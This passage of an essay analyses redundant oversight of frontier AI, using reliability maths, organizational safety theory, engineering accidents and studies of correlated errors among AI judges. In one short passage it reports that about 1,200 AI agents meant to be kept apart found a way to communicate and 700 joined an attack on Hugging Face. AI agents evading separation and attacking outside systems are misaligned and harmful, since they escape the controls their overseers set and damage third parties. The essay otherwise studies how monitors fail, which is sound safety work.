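Suppose g is 10%, perhaps because all three reviewers learned their methods from the same manual, which omits one kind of attack. Each reviewer still misses 20% of dangers overall, so q must be 11.1%. With the any-one rule, two reviewers let a danger through 11.1% of the time and three let it through 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for three reviewers whose errors were independent. A fourth reviewer lowers the figure to just over 10%, and adding more can't bring it below 10%, because extra reviewers reduce only the separate misses.

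Shared misses also change which decision rule is best. Two-of-three now lets through 13.1% of dangerous models, only three percentage points more than the any-one rule. If false alarms are still independent, the any-one rule stops 14.3% of safe models. With one dangerous model in a hundred, the any-one rule is now better than two-of-three only if a dangerous release does at least about 450 times as much harm as stopping a safe model, up from 140 times when misses were independent. A developer could reasonably object that the any-one rule stops many safe models and catches few additional dangerous ones. This is also a reason to find reviewers who miss different things, because they would make the rule more useful.

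### The beta factor and the effective number of reviewers

Engineers call the shared portion of a part's failures its beta factor. For a reviewer, it is g divided by the reviewer's total chance of a miss. In the example it is 0.10 / 0.20, or one half, so half of each reviewer's misses have a cause that makes all the others miss too.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. For electronics that are deliberately different from each other, they cite an expected range of only about 0.005 to 0.05 from IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment. A beta factor of one half is much higher, but measurements on a panel of AI judges suggest that it is plausible for AI reviewers.

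The correlation between two reviewers' misses, written r, is another way to describe how often they err together. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss together. If one reviewer misses with probability a and the other with probability b, then

chance that both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

When each reviewer misses 20% of dangers, the chance that both miss the same danger is 0.04 + 0.16r. For the two similar reviewers in the example, that chance is 11.1%, so r is about 0.44. This is slightly lower than the beta factor because the two numbers measure different things.

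The correlation also gives an effective number of reviewers, the number of independent reviewers whose average judgment would be as dependable as the panel's:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey research, where ten members of one family tell a pollster less about a city than ten strangers do. If the correlation r is 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8 and a hundred to 1.98, and the figure never reaches two however many are added. At the example's correlation of 0.44, the limit is 2.25.

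The effective number is a useful warning against counting reviewers, but it gives a poor estimate of risk when put back into Landau's multiplication. It describes the panel's average judgment, whereas under the any-one rule a danger gets through only if every reviewer misses it. If 2.25 independent reviewers each missed 20% of dangers, multiplication would give a 2.7% chance that all of them miss a given danger, but in the example the chance never gets below 10%.

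### One different reviewer

Suppose the developer keeps one of its reviewers and adds an outsider whose misses are fully independent of that reviewer's. If the outsider also misses 20% of dangers, both will miss the same danger only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which is better than any number of similar reviewers can do in the common-cause model. If false alarms are also independent, the pair stops 9.8% of safe models, compared with 14.3% for three similar reviewers, because there is one fewer reviewer to raise a false alarm.

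The outsider can be less reliable than the people already there. An independent reviewer who misses 49% of dangers would bring the joint figure to 9.8%, still below the 10% floor. Dung and Mai similarly argue that AI safety researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it tends to fail in different conditions from the rest.

Full independence is hard to find, though, and it matters more when the outsider is weak. If the outsider misses 20% of dangers and the correlation with the first reviewer is 0.1, both miss 5.6% of dangers, which is still a large improvement. If the outsider misses 40% at the same correlation, both miss almost 10%, and most of the advantage over a panel of similar reviewers is lost. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise treat complete independence as an ideal. In their calculations, even auditors that use another company's AI model share some misses with the system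 they audit.

### Is there really a floor?

The claim that one independent reviewer beats any number of similar ones depends on the 10% floor, which is an assumption. The common-cause model divides dangers sharply into those that everyone misses and those that each reviewer might miss separately. But some dangers may be harder to spot than others, with no clear line between hard and impossible ones.

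A different calculation allows for this. Suppose a reviewer's chance of missing a danger is about 6% or less for half of all dangers, above 90% for about one in forty, and somewhere in between for the rest. (The exact assumption is a beta distribution with parameters 0.25 and 1, which is unrelated to the beta factor.) Each reviewer still misses 20% of dangers on average, and two reviewers still both miss 11.1%. But the chance that all k reviewers miss a danger is now 1/(1 + 4k), which keeps falling as the panel grows.

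| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot | All miss, if dangers vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

If dangers vary in this way, six similar reviewers do as well as one existing reviewer and one independent outsider, and seven do better. Hiring the outsider would still usually be the better choice, since one outsider adds as much as five more similar reviewers, but it would be wrong to claim that no number of similar reviewers can match that pair.

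Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same comparison for reviewers who each miss 10% of dangers and whose misses have a correlation of 0.44. Nine such reviewers would all miss a danger 4.6% of the time if they share a blind spot, and 0.9% of the time if dangers vary in difficulty. Both models give the same joint miss rate for two reviewers, so researchers would have to study panels of at least three to tell which is true. The floor in the common-cause model is therefore the highest that fits a given miss rate and correlation, and the real floor may be lower.

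Engineers have another reason to doubt a fixed floor. *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* (Harden, 2017), a set of slides for NASA, estimates how much backup communication lines add to a spacecraft's reliability. Harden assumed that a single line fails once in 1,000 missions, so two independent lines would both fail once in a million. Allowing for failures with a common cause, he put the figure at once in 14,300. He took data on shared failures from the nuclear industry because there was too little from space launches.

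Harden's estimated risk of failure kept falling as he added lines, reaching one in 233,200 with eight. He assumed that events disabling all eight lines are rarer than those disabling both lines of a pair, whereas the common-cause model assumes that a shared failure always disables every line. But the second line removed 93% of the original risk, and the next six together removed less than 7%. Harden concluded that using more than four lines would add weight, cost and delay for only slight gains.

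### What the calculations leave out

These formulas all treat misses as equally bad. But if the dangers that everyone misses tend to be new, and new dangers tend to be the most harmful, a 10% chance of a shared miss may be much worse than it looks. A tester who catches only familiar problems could lower the overall miss rate a lot but hardly reduce the expected harm.

An extra part can also cause a disaster. Downer imagines a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of the engines that fail explodes and destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the lower risk of losing every engine. Boeing has argued on similar grounds that its 777 is safer with two engines. Overseers of AI might create a similar risk if they need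 deep access to a dangerous model, since each organization that holds a copy is another place someone could steal it from.

Reviews also cost money and take time. Under the any-one rule, the developer can save money by having reviewers work in turn and stopping at the first objection, as in the hierarchies that Sah and Stiglitz describe. In the example with independent errors, a dangerous model would then go through 1.24 reviews on average instead of three. But a safe model would still go through 2.85, and most models are safe, so the developer would save little and wait longer. Communication takes time too. Ten reviewers need 90 briefings if each briefs every other reviewer separately, but only ten if each briefs the whole group at once.

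The formulas also reduce each reviewer's opinion to a yes or a no. Real reviewers can discuss what they find, and three weak suspicions may together make a strong case for stopping a release that no reviewer would have objected to alone. But a confident reviewer can also talk the other two out of a correct objection. Letting reviewers confer can therefore make them better informed but their errors less independent.

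Finally, the example assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of dangers, regardless of the rule or the number of other reviewers. Real overseers choose how hard to work, as Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* emphasizes, and may relax when others are checking too. With independent errors and the any-one rule, three reviewers would let through more dangers than one careful reviewer only if relaxing raised each one's miss rate from 20% to more than 58%. The rule may also affect what reviewers report. Someone whose single objection can stop a release may wait for stronger evidence before objecting, which would mean fewer false alarms and more misses than in the table.

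## What do high-reliability theory and normal accident theory say about redundant organizations?

Formulas for panels of reviewers cannot show whether people in a real organization catch each other's mistakes. Since the 1980s, two groups of social scientists have studied organizations that run dangerous technology. High-reliability theorists argue that some of these organizations avoid serious accidents for many years, partly because their members check and back up one another. Normal accident theorists argue that certain kinds of system will have a serious accident sooner or later, and that backups can help cause it.

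### Field studies of organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, became interested in disasters that organizations seemed to have brought on themselves, such as the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they decided to start with organizations that could easily have had a disaster but had not, rather than with failures. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran an electricity grid and a nuclear plant. They mostly watched people work, because they did not yet know enough to write useful questionnaires.

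The organizations stayed safe in different ways. Air traffic controllers keep well away from danger by following fixed rules, such as leaving five miles between planes, and relatively few leave the job each year. A carrier launches and lands jets on one short runway that rocks with the sea, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about 20, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts considered carriers the most extreme case they had studied (*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, 1987).

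A jet lands on a carrier by catching one of four cables, each with its own machine below deck that brings the plane to a stop. The jet might catch any of them, so the crew must set all four machines by hand for the plane's weight. A setting that is too heavy can make the cable tear the hook off the plane, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the four machines, two control stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners wait for a departure from the routine rather than follow every word.

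By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on one carrier, the Enterprise, and these had required about a million settings. The ship had no record of a wrong setting that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. It is unclear how much redundancy contributed to this impressive record, because the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time. The teams may have made very few errors, or many that the listeners caught.

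The cross-checks on settings are close to duplication. Much of the ship's other redundancy is overlap, because a ship has no room for spare departments. Some units normally work below capacity, so they can take on the work of a unit that fails. Most officers could also do several jobs besides their own in an emergency. The ship has only one center for directing combat, for example, but each of the center's tasks has a backup somewhere on the carrier or its escort ships.

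### What the carriers' redundancy depended on

Constant practice was essential. During heavy flight operations the crew might set the landing machines 600 to 1,000 times in a day, and even people who knew their jobs were usually training for another. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. Downer describes a similar problem with a mechanical backup. In 1995 the US aviation regulator criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because its spare part did so little work that it could break without anyone noticing.

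Authority was also unusual for a military organization. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish anyone for being wrong, and they often congratulated those who were right. Letting any one person stop operations would produce many false alarms in a large group, but a pause on deck presumably does little harm, and someone can check the problem at once. Roberts reports that in emergencies at all three organizations, decisions similarly moved to whoever knew most, whatever their rank.

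The power to stop something is not enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026 and became trapped. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he later died. A sailor on a flight deck, by contrast, has trained for emergencies and knows that stopping is part of the job.

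People on the carriers also had good reasons to cooperate. Officers competed for promotion, but each gained when the whole unit did well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information. Such habits can lapse quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese ship and sank it. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anesthesia, a sonar operator and a technician failed to question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required them to do so.

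Finally, the crews could see within seconds when a slightly wrong setting let the cable run out too far, so they could learn from small errors before a large one could kill someone.

These studies can't show which habits made the organizations succeed, because the researchers chose organizations that had already succeeded. Roberts illustrates the problem with a story, probably invented, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. Some of the checks on a carrier may be just as obsolete. A later paper, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, finds a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control, one of the three original cases.

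### Charles Perrow and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The emergency backup pumps started as designed, but the operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

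The industry responded with better training and equipment. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, called such steps useful but minor. He thought the trouble lay in two properties of the plant, which he described more fully in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

Perrow expected "normal" accidents in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, such as nuclear plants. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators do not expect. In a tightly coupled one, trouble in one part spreads quickly to others and leaves little time to step in. A university is complex but usually has time to correct a mistake, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple in its workings. Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

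Backups can make a system more complex. If each of four parts gets a spare, the number of pairs of parts rises from six to 28. The parts in most pairs will never affect each other, but designers have to find the few pairs that do interact. The spares also need equipment to bring them into use. Downer explains that when an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor has to detect the failure, cut off the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up for the lost thrust, and each of these steps can go wrong. Perrow thought that the space shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not predict how it would behave.

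Still, he did not reject redundancy. He wrote that two engines are better than one, and four better than two. His theory gives a reason to ask what else a spare will affect, but no formula for when a system has too many spares.

### The DC-10 and Kegworth

Downer uses two aircraft accidents from 1989 to show how redundancy can fail even when there are enough spares. In one, a DC-10 lost all three hydraulic systems that moved its controls, and the crew steered with the engines. Each system had its own pumps and fluid reservoir, and the pumps drew on power sources of different designs. The manufacturer had also tried to protect the plane against flying metal, but fragments of the tail engine cut through every system.

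Pilots had no training for this. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but the broken engine had destroyed the hydraulics, which served a different function. An engineer who calculated the chance of losing all three engines, and then the chance of three separate hydraulic faults, would have missed this accident. It is a good example of the interactions that concerned Perrow.

The other plane was a twin-engine British Midland Boeing 737 that crashed near the English village of Kegworth, killing more than 40 people. One engine failed, and the pilot shut down the healthy one. Downer gives more than one explanation for this. He writes that investigators thought a miswired warning system had misled the pilot. Elsewhere he treats the shutdown as a mistake that pilots under stress make fairly often. Vibration gauges in the cockpit correctly showed which engine had failed, but the pilot disregarded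 them because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

On either explanation, the two engines were less redundant than they looked. The plane could fly on one, but its safety depended on a single warning system and a single decision about which engine to keep running.

### Who or what chooses between the spares?

The Kegworth problem is general. If two parts do the same job, something has to decide when one has failed and which one to trust. That arbiter can be a single point of failure, a part whose failure is enough to defeat the whole system. A second arbiter doesn't remove the difficulty, because something must then choose between the two.

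In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upward because of a faulty acceleration sensor. The crew landed safely. The plane had a backup sensor, but its designers had assumed that a broken sensor would send no voltage. This one sent a high voltage, so the computer could not detect that it had failed, and the backup did not help.

Engineers try to make the arbiter simpler than the parts it chooses between, so that it will fail less often. They can also make a person the arbiter, because a person may respond to a fault that no designer imagined. But a person who watches a reliable system for a rare failure is likely to get bored, and gets little practice at handling one.

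The carriers also had an arbiter, the control tower. Rochlin and colleagues noted that all four landing machines could have the wrong setting only if the error came from the tower. The Navy had put several further cross-checks there. This seems sensible, since one mistake in the tower would defeat all the separation elsewhere, though the cross-checks only make such a mistake less likely.

### Scott Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

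In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal looked like a success for high-reliability theory because American forces had redundant backups and strict discipline, and the United States had gone through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear war. Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near misses. The book covers the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the North American system for warning of attack, and the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber at Thule, Greenland.

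A safety device led to a near miss during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 25, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a person and fired at it. The site had an alarm connected to other bases because officers had warned that Soviet agents might try to sabotage American defenses. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm wrongly signaled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

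The alarm system turned a minor false alarm in one place into a far more dangerous one in another, as Perrow would expect. But someone noticed the error and stopped the planes, as high-reliability theorists would hope. Many near misses can support either theory, because something went wrong and something else prevented the disaster. Sagan's evidence is strongest against the idea that a record without accidents proves an organization is safe.

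*Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* recounts that the bomber that crashed at Thule was carrying four nuclear bombs and contaminated the surrounding area with plutonium. The United States had been keeping armed bombers in the air so that some would survive an attack on their bases. This redundancy protected against such an attack but created the risk of an accident with nuclear weapons. The country ended the practice the day after the crash.

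Sagan concluded that redundancy, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan says that political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible by requiring it to be able to strike at any moment and never have a serious accident. He did not blame incompetent officers, and even thought the military had done better than anyone should have expected.

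### The reply, and what both sides accept

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had deliberately picked organizations in which a normal accident was always possible and asked how they performed so well. It had not promised that good management could prevent every accident. The record supports him on this, since Rochlin and colleagues had already accepted in 1987 that both theory and experience gave good grounds for Perrow's view of most such organizations.

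Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for debate, while a complex one needs people on the spot to use their own judgment. He thought no organization could do both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies both theories to AI, describes how high-reliability organizations try to do so by setting goals and teaching a common culture from the center while letting people make decisions locally. The group's findings on carriers suggest that this can work, at least with a crew that lives and trains together.

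*Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to Perrow, reports that he still held that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. The two positions can both be true. If good practice makes an accident happen once in a hundred years instead of once in ten, the accident is still inevitable in the long run, but the practice is well worth having.

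This also lets each side explain almost any record after the fact, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organization has not had its accident yet, while his opponents can say that an organization that has an accident had stopped being highly reliable, as the APSF newsletter does of the Greeneville.

According to both theories, backups alone do not make an organization safe. Roberts writes that redundancy by itself did not account for the reliability she saw, and she gives much of the credit to people who stayed alert to what they might be missing. On either theory, a backup is more useful when people understand the system, hear about small errors early and have time to correct them.

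### Do these conditions hold for overseers of frontier AI?

Several writers have compared AI developers with the organizations in these studies. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that where an error could be catastrophic, people and AI systems together must work as a high-reliability organization. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that high-reliability practices should help developers but are not a panacea. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare developers with the organizations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. These works are mainly about organizations that build or use AI, so applying them to a group of separate overseers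 is an inference.

If that inference is right, most of the conditions that helped the carriers are weak or missing in frontier AI oversight. An outside evaluator may review only a few frontier models a year, and each differs from the last. Putting thousands of questions to each model gives the evaluator practice at testing, but the hard part is judging whether the results make a release unsafe. Practice reviews of models with deliberately hidden flaws would more closely resemble the carriers' training.

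Feedback is even poorer. If an evaluator passes a dangerous model, the harm may come months later or never come to light. A false alarm is even harder to discover, because nobody can see whether an unreleased model would have been safe in use. Sometimes the feedback comes from a victim. Perez notes that in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

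Deadlines make this worse. Rochlin and colleagues observed that the Navy prided itself on getting things done and was reluctant to admit that a ship was unready until the problem was serious. A company competing to release a model has at least as much reason to be reluctant to admit that the model is unready, and its reviewers may have only weeks to assess it.

The clearest difference is that a young sailor has the authority to halt flight operations, while a third-party evaluator has no authority to halt a release. One reason may be that false alarms are more disruptive in AI. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. The company argued that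 the weakness was narrow and already known. Whoever was right, few governments or developers would let every overseer order a stop of almost three weeks, though they might accept a two-day stop while somebody checks the objection.

When overseers' reports conflict, the developer's executives usually decide which to believe. All the overseers therefore depend on the executives, much as both engines at Kegworth depended on one pilot. Transluce's findings at OpenAI have a second route, since they also go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But if the committee and the executives disagree, someone still has to decide between them.

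Normal accident theory probably applies more to AI agents at work than to reviews before a release. Perez argues that governments should treat failure as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems such as these agents. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. This is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow described. By contrast, a release can usually wait, because the company sets the deadline and managers can move it. An extra reviewer before release is therefore unlikely to set off a chain of failures, though the review may take time and money. Adding an extra automatic monitor or shutdown tool to agents that are already running needs more caution, because it could interact with the agents or the other safeguards in untested ways.

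## Why do separate reviewers make the same mistakes?

Separate reviewers make the same mistakes for three main reasons: they may have the same design, they may depend on the same surroundings or source of information, or the case may be hard for everyone. The correlation between their misses doesn't show which cause is responsible, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. For instance, replacing a reviewer with one of a different design won't help if the new reviewer reads the same faulty report as the others.

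### The same design: Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after launch, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the accident to two computers that tracked the rocket's movements. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup in case the first failed.

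The software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. It calculated a number that depended on horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 gained considerably faster, and the number became too large for the format used to store it. The spare computer shut down first, and the active one failed for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle later. The rocket's main computer then treated an error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

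A spare copy is a good defense against random faults, such as a burnt-out chip, because the same chip in the other computer will probably survive. Lions found that the Ariane program's culture addressed only random faults. Designers had therefore programmed each computer to shut down after any software error and leave the work to the other. But every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so both computers shut down even though they were in good working order. The error was in a calculation that the rocket didn't need after lift-off.

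The people who checked the software also shared a mistake. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They thought the other three were safe because either physics limited the values or the margin was large. Partner organizations at several levels of the project jointly agreed to this, but their agreement added little because they all relied on the same reasoning. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against flight path data. Simulations of the whole flight could have exposed the error, but they used software stand-ins for the two computers.

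### The same surroundings: the volcanic ash flight

The failure of all four engines on a British Airways 747 in 1982 illustrates the second cause. SKYbrary's *B742, en-route, south southeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 1982* says the crew were flying at night at 37,000 feet and did not know that a nearby volcano had recently erupted. According to Scientific American's *June 24, 1982*, volcanic ash had melted inside the engines and then hardened again.

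All four engines had the same design, as did Ariane's computers. But four different makes of engine would probably have stopped too, because they would all have taken in the same ash. A warning about the eruption would have helped more than different engines.

Separate reviewers can make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. Suppose three reviewers of a chemistry model use the developer's test log, which stops an hour before the end of testing because the file reached its maximum size. If the model gave dangerous answers only during that missing hour, all three reviewers will miss them, even if they use different methods and work for different employers.

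Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade the evidence in an audit separately from the auditor. They ask who could have altered a record, and note that even an unaltered record may be incomplete. They cite a company that keeps a register of 3,413 web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of their content, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly its tool's size limit. An auditor could prove that nobody had tampered with such a reading without knowing what the missing part contained.

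### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The third cause is harder to notice because the reviewers may have nothing in common. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, which applies von Neumann's voting circuits to software. Several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Supporters of the method assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

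Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. It described a simple anti-missile program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, a different set for each student, before it entered the experiment.

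The researchers then ran all 27 of the students' programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Twenty-three of the students' programs were correct more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests, roughly a tenth as many. Three or more versions failed together on 704 tests, when less than one such case would be expected under independence, and eight versions failed together on two tests.

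Copying between friends does not seem to explain this, because every shared fault in the first analysis involved students at both universities. Some of the faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge. In one part of the task, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

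Knight and Leveson's counts show that N-version programming would have helped, and they did not conclude that it was useless. An average version failed 702 times in a million tests. If we choose three versions at random, at least two of them fail together about 37 times in a million, which makes the group about 19 times as reliable as a single program. But if the versions failed independently, this would happen only about once in a million tests. An engineer who assumed independence would expect a system more than 30 times as safe as the real one.

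They also suggest that testing may leave shared faults behind. A compiler or an ordinary test may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes, but miss those that come from common misconceptions. If this is also true of AI, an outside evaluator has a harder job than the developer's safety team, because the team will already have found the easy dangers and the remaining ones will tend to be those that other people also miss.

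The experiment used students, one problem, and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Few of the students had much professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others, so the result should not be attributed to inexperience alone. More experiments could show how widely the result applies, but Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that software can fail too rarely for tests to confirm that different versions fail independently.

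### How difficulty makes failures coincide

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a theory of how independently developed programs can fail on the same inputs. As Ghanem and Al-Bander explain, it rests on a "difficulty function", which gives the chance of failure for each input. The same reasoning applies to reviewers, who can make the same mistakes on difficult cases even when they work separately.

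Let θ be the chance that a reviewer picked at random will miss a particular danger. If two reviewers work separately, the chance that both miss that danger is θ². Averaging over all dangers gives

chance that both miss = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is Landau's multiplication. The variance measures how much dangers differ in how hard they are to detect. Unless all dangers are equally hard to detect, the variance is above zero, and two reviewers will miss the same dangers more often than they would if their errors were independent.

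Suppose that reviewers miss 5% of easy dangers and 80% of hard ones, and that one danger in five is hard. Each reviewer then misses 20% of dangers overall. If their misses were independent across all dangers, two reviewers would both miss 4%. Instead they both miss 13%, almost all of them hard. The reviewers never speak to each other, and for any given danger, whether one misses it does not change the chance that the other does. The figure is higher than 4% only because the dangers that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other.

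Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended this theory to programs developed by different methods, which may be prone to fail on different inputs. Suppose that half of all dangers are chemical and half involve computer code. A chemist misses 5% of the chemical dangers and 35% of the others, while a programmer does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but both miss only 1.75%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Two reviewers can therefore do better than Landau's formula allows if each is good at what the other finds hard.

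### When AI models check AI models

People don't have time to read everything a frontier model writes, so researchers increasingly use other AI models as judges. These judges could make the same mistakes for any of the three reasons, since different companies' models often have similar designs and are trained on similar data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three sets of answers. In one, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. In another, 71 models answered 14,042, and in the third, 20 models rated how well resumes matched job descriptions. For the multiple-choice sets, the study measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

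In the 71-model collection, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time if they guessed at random. They actually chose the same one 60% of the time. In the larger collection, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

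These figures measure whether a mistake would show up as a disagreement. If two judges give different wrong answers, anyone comparing the answers can see that at least one is wrong, but if they give the same wrong answer, the second judge seems to confirm the first.

Models tended to make more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were both more accurate. In the 71-model collection, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often than two average models. In the larger collection, accuracy had a smaller effect, about five points, and sharing a company added about seven.

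Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, since every firm had the same job description. Still, having 20 firms protects an applicant whom the models undervalue far less than it would if the firms chose independently.

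### More capable models err more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They first had to deal with a problem of measurement. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time by chance. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The researchers corrected for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

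CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is zero if two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and one if they agree completely. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a confident choice counts differently from a near-tie.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same band. On both sets of questions, the models' similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. Hard questions made the models only slightly more alike, so question difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

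In another experiment, nine models judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

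Kim and colleagues' explanation for this sort of bias is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. A judge from another company may therefore still mark unfairly if the two models have the same misconceptions. Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and did not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

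### Nine judges, two votes

A panel of judges might correct for the biases of a single one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had provided labels, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

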